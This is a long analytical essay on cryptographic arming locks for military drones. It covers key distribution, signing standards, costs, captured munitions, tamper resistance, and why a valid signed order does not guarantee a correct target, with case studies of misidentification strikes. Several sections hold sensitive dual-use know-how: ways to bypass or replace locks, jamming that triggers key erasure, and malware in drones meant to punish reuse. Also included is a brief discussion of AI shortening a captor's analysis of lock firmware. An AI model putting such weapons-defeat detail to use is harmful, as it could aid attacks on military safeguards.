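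3. The control unit loads the encrypted key and later attaches an authentication tag to every command.
4. Both sides change their working key after a set number of messages, so that an enemy who works out one key can read only a few commands.
5. During the flight, the munition can erase the mission key from permanent memory and keep it only in memory that goes blank when the power fails.

The control unit can also create a second key for a forward observer near the target, who then takes over the drone without learning the first key. Drones in storage hold no mission key, so looting a depot doesn't expose one, and nobody has to change the keys in crated drones. Weinstein and colleagues insist on protection against forged commands in every case, but they treat secrecy as less important if the enemy would have no time to react to an intercepted message.

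The patent is only a design, however, and it protects the link between a crew and its weapon without verifying that anyone above the crew ordered the attack. An arming lock would also have to require a signed order from headquarters. When it accepts the mission key, it should require a signature from an approved control unit, which the patent makes optional. Otherwise, a thief who reads the munition's label can encrypt his own key for it.

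American policy has since moved towards fewer rules for small drones. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), the memo that set the 30-day deadline for arming requests, classes drones of up to 55 pounds as consumables and says they should not have to meet older communications requirements that raise costs or delay delivery. The U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (2026) lets units fly small drones without the usual security authorization if neither the drone nor its controller connects to a military network. The guidance accepts that buying drones quickly means taking "more cybersecurity risk". Commanders must make sure a drone's data is protected, but the guidance names no encryption standard.

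It is unclear whether these exemptions would release a drone's arming lock from the post-quantum rules, which are new. The ban on network connections could also complicate key distribution, because a controller that may not connect to the military network can't download certificates from headquarters. Someone has to carry them over on a separate device, and if that device later connects to the network, the unit may need the authorization that the Army wanted to spare it.

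### Signing in open-source autopilots

Many small drones run free autopilot software such as ArduPilot, which exchanges commands with the operator in a format called MAVLink. The Draper patent cites a 2013 Air Force thesis on MAVLink's vulnerabilities. MAVLink 2 added optional "signing", which is really a shared-key authentication code with a 32-byte key. Signing adds 13 bytes to each message for a link number, a timestamp and a 6-byte code. To prevent replay, the drone rejects a message whose timestamp is older than that of the last one it accepted.

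MAVLink signing adds 13 bytes to each message, which take a tenth of a second to send at 1 kbit/s, and each guess at a code has one chance in 281 trillion of being right. Authentication is therefore practical even on a hobbyist's drone. But signing stays off until someone sets a key, and if that person sends the key by radio, anyone listening can copy it. The autopilot also stores the key on the same computer that flies the drone, which breaks the separation principle. Signing can keep strangers from taking over a drone, but it doesn't limit what the drone's own software or operator can do.

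### What a lock adds to the price

The defence secretary's memo estimates that America's adversaries together make millions of cheap drones a year. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked manufacturers for more than 300,000 drones, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. That is still a huge number compared with nuclear weapons. The planned price was about $5,000 per drone in the first round and $2,300 in the last.

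No army seems to have published the price of an arming lock for such a drone, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose that, for each drone, the chip, the switch and their assembly cost $20, and two minutes of a technician's time costs $2. Suppose also that the design, the fuze review and the system for issuing keys cost $10 million in total, however many drones the army buys.

| Drones built | Cost of the lock per drone | Share of a $2,000 drone | Share of a $500 drone |
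|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,022 | 51% | 204% |
| 300,000 | $55 | 3% | 11% |
| 3 million | $25 | 1% | 5% |

The fixed costs make a lock for a single small fleet very expensive, but a standard lock used in many types of drone could be cheap. A standard lock would also save validation time. *The 2027 Procurement Gate* quotes an average of 579 days, as of early 2024, to validate a cryptographic product under the main US government standard. The defence secretary wants to buy drones in small lots and revise the requirements every few months. A lock that needed new validation with each revision would always be out of date, but one validated chip could serve several generations of drones.

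### Why soldiers would share keys or switch them off

Suppose a platoon has 20 drones, each with its own mission key, and the only control unit that holds those keys breaks during an attack. The soldiers can't use any of the drones. After that, they will want the same key in every drone and a copy in every controller, and they may write it on the lid of the crate. A single captured drone could then expose the platoon's whole stock, which the separate keys were meant to prevent.

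Soldiers will also reuse an old key if getting a new one means driving to headquarters under fire. If a certificate expires during a battle, the unit will try to turn the check off. Senior commanders can be tempted to bypass safeguards too, as the disputed story of the eight zeros suggests. The defence secretary's memo encourages soldiers to assemble drones from commercial parts, swap payloads and update software within hours, so a unit could end up with drones that nobody registered for keys.

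Orders and training won't remove these pressures, but designers can reduce them by making the secure method nearly as fast as the insecure one. If a signing device is unavailable 2 percent of the time, a second officer with her own device and certificate cuts that to 0.04 percent if the failures are independent, and neither officer has to copy the other's private key. A lock could also warn the crew a week before a certificate expires. In an emergency, it could accept a sealed reserve certificate that covers a few munitions for one day and leaves a record of its use. The reserve certificate is still a weakness, but a much smaller one than a shared key that works for months.

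Automatic key erasure creates similar pressure. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Approved Data and Comms Protection for Unmanned Systems* advertises encryption products for drones with remote erasure and "Heartbeat Signal Zeroize". To zeroize keys is to erase them deliberately, and the name suggests that the device does this when a regular signal stops arriving. This protects the keys if the drone comes down behind enemy lines. But an enemy who jams the signal could trigger the same erasure in a drone that is still flying, and a crew that lost several drones this way would probably disable the feature.

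### Keys for allies

Allies may need to command each other's munitions. For example, a Polish observer might be the only person who can see the target of an American drone. Giving both armies the same key is a quick solution, but then a leak in either army exposes both, and neither can change the key without the other.

Certificates work better. American headquarters could sign a certificate authorizing the Polish observer's public key for 20 munitions in one area for three days. When the certificate expired, his authority would end without anyone changing a key in the munitions.

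The two armies would still need compatible equipment. The Polish device would have to produce a signature that the American lock can check, which in a few years will probably mean ML-DSA-87. NSA's rules don't bind other countries, though NSA recognizes that some will follow them to stay compatible. If the exchange includes classified information, American officials must also review and approve its disclosure.

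The American exemptions for small drones make cooperation with allies harder. The 2025 memo exempts them from STANAG 4856, which TWZ's *Pentagon Just Made A Massive, Long Overdue Shift To Arm Its Troops* describes as a NATO standard for common drone control systems. This saves money on each drone, but an allied observer may need a different controller for every American model. A common format for signed orders would be a much smaller standard, and it would let allied officers authorize an attack while the drone's own crew continued to fly it.

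## Captured munitions and tamper resistance

An army that uses thousands of munitions a month will lose some to the enemy intact. Some fail to explode, some run out of fuel and land, and retreating troops leave others behind, as Georgian soldiers did with their Polish Grom missiles. According to Radio Svoboda's *Технології війни під мікроскопом*, Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in May 2026 that Russia planned to build 7.3 million FPV (first-person view) drones that year. Operators steer these drones by watching video from their cameras. If one in 100 came down intact, Ukrainian troops could collect 200 a day.

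A captor may want to fire the munition, learn its secrets, forge commands to munitions still in service, or copy the design. An arming lock affects these aims very differently.

| Aim | What the captor needs | What an arming lock does |
|---|---|---|
| Fire this munition | A live warhead and a way to set it off | Stops him from using it as it is, but not from replacing the lock |
| Learn its secrets | Time with the radio, sensors and software | Nothing; the lock is one more thing for him to study |
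| Forge commands to others | A key that can sign or authenticate orders | Stops him, provided no munition stores a key that works for others |
| Copy the design | Measurements, materials and a supply of parts | Nothing; he can leave the lock out of his copies |

A lock can give a captor additional information. If the captured drone still holds its last authorization token, the captor can read what kinds of targets the officer expected to find, where and when. The lock should therefore erase each token once it expires, and headquarters should keep a copy in case someone later has to establish who authorized an attack.

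### Replacing the lock

Some permissive action links can ruin a nuclear weapon that a thief tampers with, but a drone's ordinary explosive still works with a different fuze. A captor can therefore throw away the lock with the rest of the electronics instead of defeating it.

Armies already take captured drones apart. Radio Svoboda describes a Ukrainian navy workshop that receives Russian drones from the southern front. Sappers remove the warhead, and specialists then study the radio and software. The workshop repairs drones that aren't too badly damaged and gives them to Ukrainian units. It uses the rest for spare parts. The article doesn't mention arming locks, so it shows only that captors have the skills and patience to rebuild captured drones.

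The lock still makes reuse slower. Suppose soldiers could relaunch an unlocked drone after an hour's work, while a locked one needs ten hours in a workshop. Converting 200 locked drones would then take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one technician. This delay would prevent troops who overrun a position from using its drones the same afternoon, but an organized army can easily spare a technician to convert them.

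The lock protects the rest of the fleet much better than it protects a captured munition, because a captor can't replace the locks in munitions he doesn't hold. Converting a captured drone gives him one explosive charge, whereas a key that could sign orders for the whole fleet might give him influence over thousands of drones that his enemy's crews are about to launch. If the munitions store only public keys, he won't find such a signing key in any wreck.

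The Ukrainian workshop found that the Orlan, a Russian reconnaissance drone, uses a circuit board that can serve as either the drone's computer or part of its ground station, depending on the settings. If a munition were built this way and stored the same keys in both roles, every wreck would give the enemy most of what it needed to run a ground station, including the keys.

### Protections and their limits

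Anti-tamper engineering delays, detects or responds to attempts to open, study or alter a device. The simplest form is a sealed enclosure. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) describes a thin opaque coating that makes a chip hard to remove or dissect without badly damaging it. A coating works best on a rare weapon, because a captor who ruins his only sample has to find another. Cheap drones provide plenty of samples. One of the workshop's specialists told Radio Svoboda that his team can study the Molniya strike drone relatively quickly because there are so many of them.

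Tamper sensors detect when someone opens the enclosure, and the usual response is to erase, or zeroize, the keys. The sensors need power while active and can raise false alarms, as Spider's tamper protection did. Even with much better sensors, if one munition in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, about 100 of 10,000 munitions would erase their keys over ten years in storage.

A loitering munition can avoid most of this problem because it needs its keys for only one flight. The lock can erase them once the maximum flight time has passed, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. If a drone with an hour's endurance lands behind enemy lines after 40 minutes, the captor has 20 minutes before the lock erases the keys. This requires only a timer, which the lock already uses to check when orders expire.

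Some forces use explosives to prevent tampering instead. Khomenko reports in *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* that Ukrainian engineers found explosive traps wired to Starlink terminals on Russian drones, citing a Telegram channel on bomb disposal. A booby trap would be a poor choice for an arming lock, which is meant to keep the warhead from exploding without an order. It could also harm a deminer, or a child who picks up the wreck.

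A security chip lets the munition use a secret key without exposing it to the munition's other parts. Designers can also make the stored public key impossible to overwrite. A well-equipped laboratory may still extract the secret key after enough attempts, which is another reason to give each munition its own key.

Encrypted firmware hides the lock's software from a captor who copies its memory. But the munition has to decrypt the software to run it, so the key must be somewhere on board. Encryption alone also doesn't reliably prevent the captor from installing different software, so the chip must reject any firmware without a valid signature from the manufacturer. This would stop a modification like the one that removed DJI's no-fly zones, unless the captor replaced the chip.

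A chip can also derive a key from its own tiny manufacturing differences instead of storing one, a technique called a physically unclonable function. These differences make many memory cells settle on 0 or 1 at power-on, in a pattern that varies from chip to chip. The pattern isn't perfectly stable, however. If each cell gives the wrong value 5 percent of the time, a chip will read a 256-bit key correctly only about twice in a million attempts. Spreading each bit over 15 cells lets the bit survive up to seven errors, and only about one attempt in 21,000 then fails.

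A captor who opens such a chip while it is switched off finds no stored key. But the key exists whenever the chip is running, so he may still be able to make the chip use it. This protection is useful for the firmware decryption key and for the individual key that authenticates short messages in flight. It adds little to checking a signed order, because that check needs no secret in the munition.

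### What captors have learned from drones

In December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. Iran said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the drone and landed it, which American officials disputed. The Aviationist (2026) describes jamming that allegedly forced the drone onto autopilot, but suggests the drone may instead have malfunctioned and come down in Iran by bad luck.

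Iran's later use of the captured RQ-170 is better documented. In February 2013, Iran released video that the drone had recorded while operating from Kandahar in Afghanistan, so the data on board had not all been erased or securely encrypted. It displayed a copy next to the original in May 2014 and showed an armed drone based on the same design in October 2016. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, judged that Iran might be close to matching the original's aerodynamics but could still be years from reproducing its more sophisticated systems. Brookings' *What Does the Downed U.S. Drone in Iran Mean for U.S. Security?*, a commentary from the time, called the capture a propaganda victory rather than a major one. The RQ-170 was not a munition, and an arming lock would not have prevented any of this.

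Ukraine has much more practice at dismantling Russian weapons, which an institution under its Defence Ministry does. These include the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* reports that the institution's researchers need months or even years to reconstruct some technologies. Some components are still nearly impossible to understand without information that their manufacturers won't share. Russian engineers had scratched the markings off some antenna chips. The chips could still be identified, but this could require an investigation with scarce equipment instead of a quick look at the label.

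In 2025 the institution received an intact Geran-3, which had run out of fuel and landed in sand without exploding. It had a jet engine, a camera and a modem that lets drones relay signals to one another. The researchers couldn't tell from a single drone whether Russia would use this equipment widely, but large numbers appeared about six months later.

By one estimate, an effective countermeasure takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three. A designer who changes a drone this often may need to hide each change for only a few months, but a signing key that stays in use for years needs protection for much longer.

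Wreckage can also expose a supply chain. A Geran-4 shot down in August 2026 contained nearly 100 foreign components, according to Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*. Twelve carried printed date codes, which encryption cannot hide, and seven of those were made in 2026, which shows that Russia was still obtaining new Western parts. Ukrainian investigators have also found Western electronics in the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition.

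Russia also studies what it captures. Mediafax's *Rusia susține că a capturat o dronă occidentală rară* reports a Russian claim that an interceptor chased a Portuguese-made Tekever AR3 reconnaissance drone for about 30 minutes before downing it over the Bryansk region. Most of the structure reportedly survived, and the drone went to a military research institute. No independent source had confirmed the capture.

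### Drones that punish reuse

In 2025, reports appeared that Ukrainian drones carried malicious code to stop Russians from reusing them. Euromaidan Press (2025) summarizes a Forbes analysis based on a video shared on social media. The code reportedly could burn out the USB port of a connected computer, prevent anyone from installing new software, or take over a reused drone and reveal its operator's position. dev.ua quotes similar claims from the Telegram channel of a project that trains Russian drone operators. The project said its people had found several infected drones at the front.

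These claims are plausible but unconfirmed. Blocking new software is a common feature of commercial electronics. Revealing the operator's position is harder, because the code has to survive the captor's modifications and transmit a signal that Ukrainian forces can receive. A careful captor could avoid all three effects by replacing the drone's electronics.

Even so, the idea has an advantage over a lock, because it can discourage reuse without being present in every drone. Suppose one drone in 20 secretly reveals its operator's position. An operator who flies 20 captured drones has a 64 percent chance of using at least one that does this. He may decide that captured drones aren't worth the risk, or insist on completely rebuilding each one. Forbes's correspondent also points out that such code requires no extra physical resources, which makes it attractive for cheap drones.

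### American policy and its audits

The US Department of Defense told the armed services in 1999 to protect critical technologies against tampering. Its current directive, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), last amended in December 2020, is meant to "prevent or delay" an enemy from exploiting critical program information, roughly the technical secrets that give a weapon its advantage. The protection must be cost-effective and depend on the harm a compromise would do and how exposed the system will be. Officials must confirm before export that a weapon meets the requirements, and people outside the program must evaluate the protection.

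The directive therefore mainly addresses captors who want to learn secrets or copy a design. A drone built from commercial parts may contain no critical information, so its managers could conclude that it needs no anti-tamper protection. But its lock would still need a public key that nobody can replace.

GAO's 2004 audit found that program managers had trouble deciding what to protect. One manager saw no need for protection because none of his program's critical technologies were classified. His office estimated that it had lost 30 systems in military operations, and the Department of Defense had reported that others were trying to reverse-engineer the technology. In another case, two services used the same critical technology but only one protected it at first, so a captor could have learned its secrets from the other service's equipment.

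Tamper protection sometimes damaged the weapon. One program applied a coating that made its system malfunction. It asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor eventually developed methods that worked.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found that the department still lacked clear direction. Four of the five programs with relevant experience had difficulty judging how much protection was enough. GAO did not evaluate whether any program's protection was sufficient, and a later GAO summary recommended that the anti-tamper program start measuring its effectiveness. These audits therefore give good evidence about bureaucratic problems but almost none about how long the protection would delay a captor. The techniques are usually classified, so outsiders can't easily estimate that delay themselves.

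### Protecting a $2,000 drone

In 2025, the US Army was looking for small drones that cost less than $2,000 (Breaking Defense, 2025). A contractor in GAO's 2004 audit estimated that anti-tamper protection for one weapon system might cost $3,372 per unit, more than the entire drone. Two other programs expected protection to raise their costs by about 10 percent. At that rate, it would add $200 to a $2,000 drone and $50 to a $500 one, though the cost of protection designed for large weapons may not fall in proportion to the price of the weapon.

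Tamper protection is also expensive to design and test. One contract to design it, test it and build it into the weapon was worth $12.5 million. That is $1,250 per drone if spread over 10,000 drones, but about $42 if spread over 300,000, so the protection, like the lock itself, needs a standard design.

How much an army should spend on tamper resistance depends on how much damage it prevents. Suppose 2 percent of its drones land intact and each one the enemy reuses does $20,000 worth of damage. Perfect protection against reuse would be worth $400 per drone. But if captors can bypass the protection nine times out of ten by discarding the lock, it is worth only $40, too little to justify a $200 sealed enclosure.

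The expensive protection makes more sense in the devices that sign orders, which hold the private keys. If 100 of them serve a fleet of 10,000 drones, protecting each device for $3,372 costs about $337,000, or $34 per drone. Protecting every drone at the same price would cost almost $34 million. An army could protect the drones with just a public key that can't be overwritten, signed firmware and a timer that erases the remaining secrets after the flight.

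### AI and the captor's timetable

AI systems became much better at cyber attacks in 2026, which could shorten the time a captor needs to defeat an arming lock. Evaluations of this ability usually involve finding software faults or breaking into simulated networks. These tests do not measure hardware attacks, such as opening a sealed device or reading a key from a chip.

Much of the work on a captured drone is still manual. A software specialist in a Ukrainian workshop told Radio Svoboda that his team has to take a drone apart by hand and work out what is on the circuit board before they can read the code. Suppose a team needs 100 days to understand a captured lock, 40 for the hardware and 60 for reading the software. An AI system that read the software ten times as fast would cut the total to 46 days, because the hardware work would still take 40.

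A time saving like this could still matter. If designers change a drone every two or three months, a captor who needs 100 days to analyze it will finish after the design has changed, but one who needs 46 days can use what he learns for a few weeks. AI also weakens protections that work mostly by making analysis tedious, such as undocumented software. It does much less against a sound digital signature, because understanding the program that checks a signature doesn't reveal the private key.

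The greater danger is a mistake in the lock's firmware, because every lock of the same design runs the same code. A captor who finds a way past the signature check in one drone may be able to unlock thousands of others without any key. That would undo the lock's main advantage, which is protecting the munitions he hasn't captured. Encrypting the firmware would delay him, but probably not for as long as the design is in service.

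The army can use the same AI systems to search for mistakes before it issues the locks, and it has the original source code, while a captor has to reconstruct the program from a wreck. A lock that only checks orders and controls one switch also needs little code, which makes a thorough search easier. But AI systems will keep improving while the munitions are in storage, so the army would have to repeat the search every few months. Crews could install any correction by cable when they load the order, provided the fuze review board had approved the new version in time.

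## Why a valid authorization does not show that the target is correct

Suppose every part of the arming lock works. The drone over the valley carries a genuine order, its clock is right, and nobody has withdrawn the order or tampered with the lock. The drone's camera picks up a truck, and the targeting computer classifies it as military. The lock checks the order and opens. If the truck belongs to the aid convoy, the drone will destroy it under a valid authorization.

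A successful check proves that the holder of an accepted key approved exactly this message, that the message names this munition, and that the munition is within the order's limits of time and place, as far as the lock can measure them. None of this is about the truck, so several questions stay open:

- *Is the object what the order describes?* The order covers "military vehicles", and only the drone's sensors and software connect those words with a particular truck.
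- *Have civilians arrived?* In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, report that investigators found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch. An order can be genuine and only minutes old when the scene it was meant for has already changed.
- *Is the attack lawful?* The mathematics of a signature works equally well on an unlawful order. Lawyers can review a weapon and its rules beforehand, but the lock cannot weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military advantage.
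- *Did the signer understand the situation?* The team behind the Kabul strike made a series of assumptions over eight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force's inspector general partly blamed "confirmation bias", as Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports. A signature from that team would have been valid, and so would one from an officer who had relied on a misleading AI summary.

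### Ten attacks against 500

An example with invented numbers shows how much these gaps could matter. Suppose an army plans 10,000 attacks. One in 1,000 would rest on a forged or missing order, and one in 20 of the rest would strike a wrong target.

| Type of attack | Without a lock | With a perfect lock |
|---|---|---|
| No valid order | 10 | 0 |
| Valid order, wrong target | about 500 | about 500 |
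| Valid order, right target | about 9,490 | about 9,490 |

The perfect lock prevents about 2 percent of the bad attacks. The army could prevent as many by reducing its target recognition error rate from 5 percent to 4.9 percent.

This comparison somewhat understates the lock's value, because forged orders may arrive many at once. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that an enemy gains control of 1,000 unlocked drones. That also averages ten a year, but losing all 1,000 at once could cause the army to lose a battle. The army can reasonably buy the lock to prevent that, as long as nobody treats the lock as evidence that the drones will hit the right targets.

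### Two crews with authority to fire

Official inquiries have examined attacks in which people authorized to fire misidentified their target. Neither of the two cases below involved a loitering munition, but an arming lock would probably have opened in both.

On March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The computer of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. A symbol on the crew's screen showed a missile coming directly towards them, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

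The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, states that the Patriot crew complied with their rules of engagement for self-defence. The identification went wrong for several reasons:

- The computer's criteria were "very broad" because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met them when it began to descend.
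- The battery sent an encrypted friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The aircraft's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit.
- Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

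The inquiry also found that Patriot training taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The friend-or-foe query is itself a cryptographic check. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy doesn't have the key, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery for every enemy missile, and one friendly aircraft in 200 has a faulty transponder. The battery will then meet five friendly aircraft that don't reply for each missile, and must use its other criteria to distinguish them. A loitering munition could use the same kind of query to avoid its own side's vehicles, but an aid truck carries no military transponder, so the lack of a reply would not distinguish it from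 an enemy vehicle.

In the second case, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighters returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to insufficient joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser.

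The crew of USS Gettysburg mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile during a real attack by Houthi forces. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the investigation, reports that the two jets were labeled "unknown" and that the crew wrongly believed their data link and friend-or-foe system were working. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that news of the faults had not properly reached senior officers.

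Investigators concluded that the cruiser captain's decision to fire was wrong given "the totality of information available" to him. In their published findings, they faulted his judgment and his crew's work, but not his right to order the shots. If the missiles had required his digital signature, he would presumably have provided it.

Revocation would not have helped much either. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but according to Air Force Times, the officer responsible for stopping the engagement did not order a halt for almost five minutes. By then, a five-minute token would have been about to expire.

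### An order for the wrong building

In the Patriot and Gettysburg cases, a working friend-or-foe system might have prevented the mistake at the last moment. An order can also contain an error before anyone signs it, and a weapon that follows that order perfectly will then hit the wrong target.

On February 28, 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon had not released its report as of mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, so it is less certain than the findings about the Tornado.

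The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that walls separated the two by about 2017, but the main American targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to this database. The American campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, which left less time to check each one.

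If these accounts are right, the missiles hit the intended building, so a lock that checked the signature, time and position would have opened. A comparison with stored photographs might have shown that the site had changed, since the planners reportedly used images about seven years old. But this check would have prevented the attack only if the lock had been designed to stay closed when it detected changes like new walls and a football pitch.

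Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. The Air Force review of the Kabul strike found no violation of law. A lock that checks for a valid signature would have treated both strikes the same way.

### The same software in a different valley

The error rate of a drone that finds its own targets depends on what it flies over as well as on its software. Suppose a program recognizes 95 percent of tanks but mistakes 2 percent of trucks and 80 percent of decoys for tanks. These rates are invented and are the same in every row below.

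| Situation | What the drone passes | Objects it classifies as tanks | Share that aren't tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 50 tanks, 50 trucks | 48.5 | 2% |
| Front line | 10 tanks, 90 trucks | 11.3 | 16% |
| After most tanks have left | 1 tank, 99 trucks | 2.9 | 68% |
| Front line with decoys | 10 tanks, 90 trucks, 30 decoys | 35.3 | 73% |

A program that looks excellent on the test range is therefore wrong two times out of three in a valley that the tanks have left. The last row is worse for the army's budget but not necessarily for civilians, because most of the errors there are attacks on decoys, which waste drones but may hurt nobody.

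In practice, the rates would also change, because snow, smoke or an unfamiliar camouflage pattern can hide a tank, and a tarpaulin can make a truck look like a tank. Patriot crews worked in conditions different from those the computer's designers had prepared for. The inquiry thought the computer's criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Errors also repeat across a fleet, because thousands of drones run the same program. If one drone misidentifies an aid truck because of an unusual load, the next will probably do the same, so sending a second drone to confirm the target provides little extra evidence.

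In Manual 5000.101, which Oktenli discusses in the Modern War Institute article, the Pentagon tells testers to expose AI-enabled weapons to deceptive inputs and to explore how they fail when conditions deteriorate. The manual doesn't report test results, and armies rarely publish error rates for particular weapons. Without figures from tests with decoys, bad weather and realistic civilian traffic, a buyer has little reason to trust a high score from the manufacturer.

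### Tying the order to one truck

The lock could check more if the officer authorized an attack on one truck that she has seen on video, instead of on military vehicles in general. Software would reduce the truck's appearance to a list of numbers, the officer would sign the list, and the drone would later compare it with a new list made from its own camera images. Signing the picture itself would not work, because even a tiny change in an image invalidates the signature, and the next video frame will always differ a little.

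The two lists never match exactly, because the truck turns and the light changes, so the designer has to choose how much difference to allow. With a strict limit, the drone may lose the truck when the truck enters shade, but with a loose one it may accept another truck of the same model.

The officer could also sign a track, which is the software's continuous record of one moving object. Oktenli would cancel a permission when the track behind it changes. But when two trucks pass close together, the software may continue the track with the wrong truck and report no change.

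Tying the order to one object can still prevent many mistakes. If the comparison works, the drone can no longer swap the officer's truck for a very different vehicle at the other end of the valley. But the targeting computer has to supply the second list, and a faulty computer could send back the officer's own list as if the camera had just produced it. To prevent this, the lock would need its own camera and recognition program. If the officer herself mistook an aid truck for an army truck, the comparison would still succeed and the drone would follow the aid truck.

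Limiting the order to certain classes of target is simpler. An order to attack only tanks is safer than one to attack any military vehicle, because civilians often drive trucks but hardly ever tanks. An order to attack only air-defence radars may be safer still, since a drone with a suitable receiver can recognize their signals. The army would have to accept that its drones will ignore many legitimate targets. This limit, too, can fail if the targeting computer misclassifies an object.

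### Musandu's release keys

Nyagudi Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed that the target's own characteristics should release the weapon. His protocol works in three stages:

1. The weapon's sensors record features of a possible target, such as its position, movement, markings, sounds and behaviour.
2. Software combines them into a "codified key". Other parts of the key contain the time and the software's conclusions about whether the target is hostile and whether it is a combatant.
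3. The key triggers one of 14 rules. One rule permits a pre-programmed attack, for example, while another forbids the attack and a third leaves it to a human operator. If a key triggers several rules at once, the weapon waits for a new key.

Musandu contrasts this with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which blocks unacceptable attacks after the weapon's software has proposed them. In Musandu's design, the weapon stays off until a key switches it on. The weapon makes a new key each time it senses the target, so a later reading can stop an attack. In his example, a missile is flying towards what its software has identified as a man planting a roadside bomb, and it aborts when the software detects that the target is actually a toddler playing marbles.

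The word "key" is misleading. A cryptographic key protects a lock because an attacker doesn't have it, but Musandu's weapon makes its own key from whatever its sensors detect, so anyone who builds a convincing decoy can make it generate a working key. The key also contains the software's judgment that the target is hostile, which is the conclusion that needs checking. If the software mistakes a bus for a tank, it writes "hostile" into the key, and the weapon switches on.

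Musandu recognizes much of this. He writes that the quality of the sensors determines how sophisticated the keys can be, and he warns of "induced attacks", in which deception or tampering causes an unwanted release. He reports no test of the protocol. One of his rules lets a weapon learn from observation that a target is hostile and then attack it, which fits poorly with his own principle that unsupervised learning should only restrain a weapon.

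His idea would work better as a veto. The lock would always require a signed order, and a second recognition program could only keep it closed. Errors in that program could then block legitimate attacks but could not cause mistaken ones. Suppose that, in the 10,000 attacks, the second program catches 60 percent of the wrong targets and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the right ones. It would prevent 300 mistaken attacks, thirty times as many as the authorization check stops, but it would also block about 475 legitimate ones. If both programs were trained on the same pictures, they would make many of the same mistakes. If the second program caught only 10 percent of the wrong targets as a result, it would prevent 50 mistaken attacks and still block about 475 legitimate ones.

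### How limits reduce the harm

The lock cannot detect a wrong target, but its limits can make a mistake less likely or less destructive. A time limit, for example, reduces the number of objects the weapon could misidentify. Suppose a drone passes one civilian truck a minute, has a 2 percent chance of mistaking each for a tank, and finds no real tank. The chance that it attacks a truck is about 70 percent if the authorization lasts an hour, 33 percent if it lasts 20 minutes, and 10 percent if it lasts five.

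A limit on area can sometimes prevent a mistaken attack. On October 3, 2015, the crew of an American gunship fired on a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew mistook it for a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres away, whose description it roughly matched. Investigators counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later reported 42. The commander of US forces in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement, so this is not a clear case of valid authority.

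But a lock that allowed fire only within 200 metres of the intended building would have stayed closed, if the order contained the right coordinates. A keep-out zone around the hospital would also have kept it closed. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* reports that the military's no-strike list had the hospital's correct location, but the crew did not have ready access to the list. The military now loads it onto aircraft in advance, according to Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016).

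A time limit would have been less useful in Kunduz. The gunship fired from about 2:08 to 2:38, even though warnings about the hospital began reaching American officials at about 2:19. A five-minute order would have expired at 2:13, but the people in charge still believed they had the right building and would probably have renewed it.

Limiting the number of munitions works best when somebody looks at the result before releasing more. Suppose an officer orders 20 drones to attack what she wrongly believes is a military convoy. If all 20 have valid tokens, all 20 may strike. Suppose instead that she authorizes two and reviews their video before signing for the other 18. If this review has a 70 percent chance of exposing the mistake, the expected number of strikes falls to 7.4.

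Such a limit restricts the number of munitions, not the number of people they kill. In Minab, two missiles killed more than 150 people. A limit of one or two offers more protection with loitering munitions, which usually carry much smaller warheads, but even one can kill everyone in a crowded bus.

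## When AI systems prepare, relay or sign the orders

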